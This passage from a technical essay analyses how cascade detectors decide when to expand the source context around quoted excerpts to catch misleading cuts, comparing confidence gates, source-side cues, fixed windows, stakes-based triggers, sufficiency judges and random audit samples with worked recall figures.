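The best reply to the argument is that some cuts leave traces. An excerpt may begin with "However", contain an ellipsis or use a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and a well-trained check may lower its confidence when it encounters one of these. Zhang and colleagues wrote programs to find such traces in their copied summaries. The program for pronouns and similar references had a correlation of 0.48 with the faults it was meant to detect, and the one for connectives had a correlation of 0.61. Neither correlated much with the annotators' label for other misleading information (both correlations were about zero), partly because that label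 was for summaries that misled in some other way.

Many cuts, such as removing "Campaigners claimed that" or "if the water is warm", leave no trace in the excerpt. If 20% of misleading excerpts contain a trace and the check is unsure about half of those, the gate escalates 10% of misleading excerpts. Even if the check reacted to every trace, the gate would escalate only 20%.

A gate can also use the local verdict, which avoids the third step of the argument. Only an excerpt that passes the local check can be misleading, so a detector could expand every "supported" excerpt and skip the rest without losing recall, if the local verdicts are right. The number of expansions skipped would depend on how strict the check is. For Claude Opus 5's quotations in the study of clinical answers, the detector would skip 62% of the expansions under the strict measure of support and almost none under the lenient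 one.

### How many misleading excerpts the cascade catches

The earlier formula for a cascade's recall left out the misleading excerpts that the gate doesn't escalate. With those included, and with e for the share that it does escalate, the formula is

recall = e × r_context + (1 − e) × r_local

where r_context is the recall of the check with context on the escalated excerpts, and r_local is the recall of the local check on the others. In a cascade that switches models, such as Do Rosario and Atef's, the last term can be large. For misleading excerpts the last term is zero, because the detector flags only a change of verdict and the local check gives only one verdict.

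Suppose a confidence gate escalates 30% of all excerpts but only 10% of the misleading ones, and the check with context catches 90% of those. Recall is

0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

Escalating 30% of excerpts at random gives

0.3 × 0.9 = 27%

The gate catches a third as many misleading excerpts as random escalation would, for about the same amount of reading. A gate helps only if it escalates a larger share of misleading excerpts than of excerpts in general, so evaluators should report both shares. A test set with 100 misleading excerpts is enough to detect a gate this poor. If the gate escalates 10 of them, the 95% interval for e, the share of misleading excerpts escalated, is about 5% to 18%, well below the 30% that random escalation would achieve.

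Evaluators can also compare a gate with random escalation across all thresholds. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) derives a formula for the average gain in accuracy from using a confidence score. In a cascade of two models, the gain depends on how much better the score predicts whether the first model is right than whether the second is. The gain is therefore small when the score mainly identifies questions that are hard for both models.

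Similar reasoning works for recall. Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen misleading excerpt gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen harmless one. If r_context is the same at every level of confidence and b is the base rate, the gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation shares, is

average gain in recall = r_context × (1 − b) × (A − ½)

With 90% recall and a 2% base rate, an A of 0.7 gives an average gain of about 18 percentage points, and an A of 0.3 gives an equal loss. A loss is quite possible because a cut can raise confidence. A misleading excerpt that omits the source's "probably" seems to support an unhedged claim fully, while an honest excerpt that keeps the word supports it only partly.

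Confidence does help in some cascades where the first model has all the evidence. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) found that escalating by confidence clearly beat random escalation at the same rate, but the cascade still accepted security errors made with a confidence of 1.0. Other results are mixed. The gate in *JevCascade* (2026) didn't beat random routing on every dataset, and the paper recommends testing it for each model and dataset. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the probability that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six sets of grading tasks, and 0.49 on a seventh.

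### What deferral theory assumes

The theory behind these cascades goes back to Chow's rule of 1970, for a classifier that may decline to answer. The classifier should decline when its probability of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on the cost of declining. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, extend this to two models. If p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities that the first and second models are right about an input x, and c is the cost of using the second, the best rule is to defer when

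p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c

If the second model is always right, this becomes Chow's rule, p₁(x) < 1 − c. The first model's confidence is also enough if the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every input. More generally, it is enough if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank inputs in the same order.

Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that confidence can fail as a signal in image classification. Their first model was a generalist, and they trained the second on dog images plus a varying fraction of the other images. Confidence worked well when the second model was also a generalist. When they kept only 2% or 4% of the other images, the second model became a dog specialist, but the confidence rule still sent it images without dogs. Confidence also did worse when they added noise to the labels or trained the models on unbalanced classes. In all three settings, it helped to use a small network to predict from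 the first model's output when the second would do better, though this network sometimes overfitted.

Both models in these experiments receive the same picture, but in a detector the second check also receives text that the first does not. The rule still holds if p₁ and p₂ are averages over all the contexts an excerpt could have come from. But p₁ then has to be the probability that nothing in the source undermines the excerpt, and the local check's confidence only measures whether the excerpt supports the claim. Training a network to predict when expansion will help doesn't fully solve this, because a rule based on the excerpt, like the excerpt-only baseline, has to treat identical excerpts the same way, whatever follows them in their sources.

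In research on deferring to human experts, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives an example in which the expert has information the model lacks, so the model couldn't separate the classes even with unlimited data. The hard part is identifying which cases to hand over. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that handing a case over can be worse than giving one model both sets of information, such as a patient's vital signs and medical history. This favours a second check that reads the excerpt and its context together.

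*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) found that escalating to a stronger model was the wrong remedy for some questions where both models lacked the necessary knowledge. Escalation is also the wrong remedy when both models receive only the excerpt.

Because maximising plain accuracy could mean never expanding the context, the rule has to weigh the two kinds of error. If a missed misleading excerpt costs M, a false alarm costs F and the reading costs c, expansion is worthwhile when

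b × r_context × M − (1 − b) × f × F > c

where b is the probability that this particular excerpt is misleading and f is the false-alarm rate. With a 2% base rate, 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the left side is 0.018M − 0.049F. Even if reading were free, a miss would have to cost about 2.7 times as much as a false alarm. If some sign in the source raised b to 20%, expansion could be worthwhile even when a miss cost only about a quarter as much as a false alarm.

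### Looking for the cut in the source

A detector has to locate the excerpt in its source anyway, so it can check the words on either side without calling a model. It could expand the context if the excerpt starts or ends mid-sentence, or if the omitted part of the sentence contains "if", "not", "may" or a reporting verb such as "claimed". This can catch cuts that leave no trace in the excerpt.

Suppose such a search finds a warning sign beside 60% of misleading excerpts and 25% of harmless ones. If 2% of excerpts are misleading, it would escalate about 26% of all excerpts. With 90% recall after expansion, the cascade would catch 54% of the misleading ones, while escalating the same share at random would catch 23%.

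Real performance might be much worse, especially in news, where reporters attribute many facts that they also accept. A search of one sentence also can't find a correction on page four. The cascade studies discussed so far don't measure this trigger on misleading excerpts. The nearest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, whose programs looked for broken references and connectives rather than missing attributions. One program looked for pronouns and similar words that referred to the wrong thing. It was right in 28 of the 32 cases it flagged, but people had found 60 such faults, so its recall was 47%.

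### A little context for every excerpt

Another option is to read the sentences around every excerpt, without a gate. In the invented test of window lengths, reading two sentences on either side caught 58.5% of misleading excerpts. Including the local check, this takes about 250 tokens per excerpt. Under the previous section's assumptions, the confidence gate that escalates 30% of excerpts uses 1,900 tokens and catches 9%.

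The size of this advantage depends on where authors put their qualifications. But with 90% recall when the restoring text is inside the window, the small window would catch more than 9% of misleading excerpts even if that text were nearby for only 11% of them. The window-size experiments described earlier concern other tasks, so they don't show how often restoring text is nearby in real cases.

Using confidence after the small expansion to decide whether to read further has the same weakness. If the restoring text is further away, the neighbouring sentences don't undermine the claim, so a good check's confidence stays high.

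### The stakes of the claim

A publisher could read the whole source every time an excerpt supports a claim about a drug dose or accuses a named person of a crime. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), another study of a cascade built on Jev, notes that if the costs of errors were known, the escalation threshold should be based on the cost of a wrong verdict relative to the cost of escalating.

High stakes don't make an excerpt more likely to be misleading. If high-stakes excerpts are misleading no more often than others, expanding the 30% with the highest stakes gives the same 27% recall as expanding at random. But if the misleading excerpts in that group would cause 80% of the total harm, catching 90% of them prevents 72% of the harm. An evaluation of this trigger should therefore report the share of harm prevented as well as recall. The harm figures here are assumptions, and the cascade studies discussed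 here don't measure an equivalent for misleading excerpts.

### Asking whether the context is sufficient

A model can also judge whether a text contains enough information, which is different from how confident it is in an answer. Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

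Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues also combined a smaller judge's verdict with a model's own confidence to decide when the model should answer. This did at least as well as using confidence alone. One model gained over 10% on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, but it gained nothing on another dataset, Musique.

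These results don't apply to a gate for misleading excerpts, because the definition deliberately allows a context to contain a wrong answer. "The filter removes lead" is sufficient to answer "Does the filter remove lead?", so even a perfect judge would not flag it as needing more text. It might flag "It removes lead", where the pronoun is unclear. Actual judges may also miss gaps, as the models in the SufficientFacts study did when they accepted evidence that people found insufficient.

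It might be better for a detector to escalate an excerpt based on how likely the surrounding text is to change the verdict. Asking whether the excerpt shows what the whole source says would probably escalate almost everything, since one sentence rarely does. *Value of Information Lattice* (2014) describes the general approach, which is to average the benefit of new information over everything it might turn out to be. A model might estimate this from the type of document and claim, but nobody seems to have tested the idea on misleading excerpts.

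Sufficiency judgements may be more useful after some expansion, for deciding whether to keep reading. If a window ends with "The following exceptions apply", there is a clear reason to continue. *S2G-RAG* (2026) searches repeatedly for evidence to answer a question. On HotpotQA, its judge accepted only 6.44% of insufficient contexts, but it also rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. In a detector, each wrong rejection would mean unnecessary reading.

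The judge should assess all the evidence together, because a misleading excerpt will often be the best single passage. *SURE-RAG* (2026) warns that a system that relies on the best single passage answers too readily when that passage looks supportive but a necessary link is missing.

### Expanding a random sample

With any gate, a detector can also expand a small random sample of the excerpts that the gate lets pass. This adds little recall but shows how well the gate is working. Suppose a publisher has 10,000 excerpts, 200 of them misleading, and the confidence gate escalates 3,000 excerpts, including 20 of the misleading ones. The check with context catches 18 of those 20. If the publisher also expands 5% of the other 7,000 excerpts, the sample of 350 will typically contain nine misleading excerpts, and the check will catch about eight.

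Each of those eight represents 20 excerpts, so the gate has let through about 160 misleading excerpts that the check with context could have caught. The publisher can estimate that only about 10% of the detectable misleading excerpts reached that check. The sample adds about 12% to the cost of expansion. People need to confirm the flags in the sample, because about 17 will be false alarms. A human audit is also needed to find the misleading excerpts that the check with context misses.

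The sample can also show where to look next. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies mistakes that a model makes with high confidence and can't identify by itself. Its method groups cases by their features and the model's confidence, gets correct labels for some cases in each group, and uses the results to guide the search. If most of the misleading excerpts found for a publisher came from press releases, the detector could expand more excerpts from press releases. It should still choose some excerpts at random, because a search guided by earlier finds may never return to a group where the first few excerpts were harmless.
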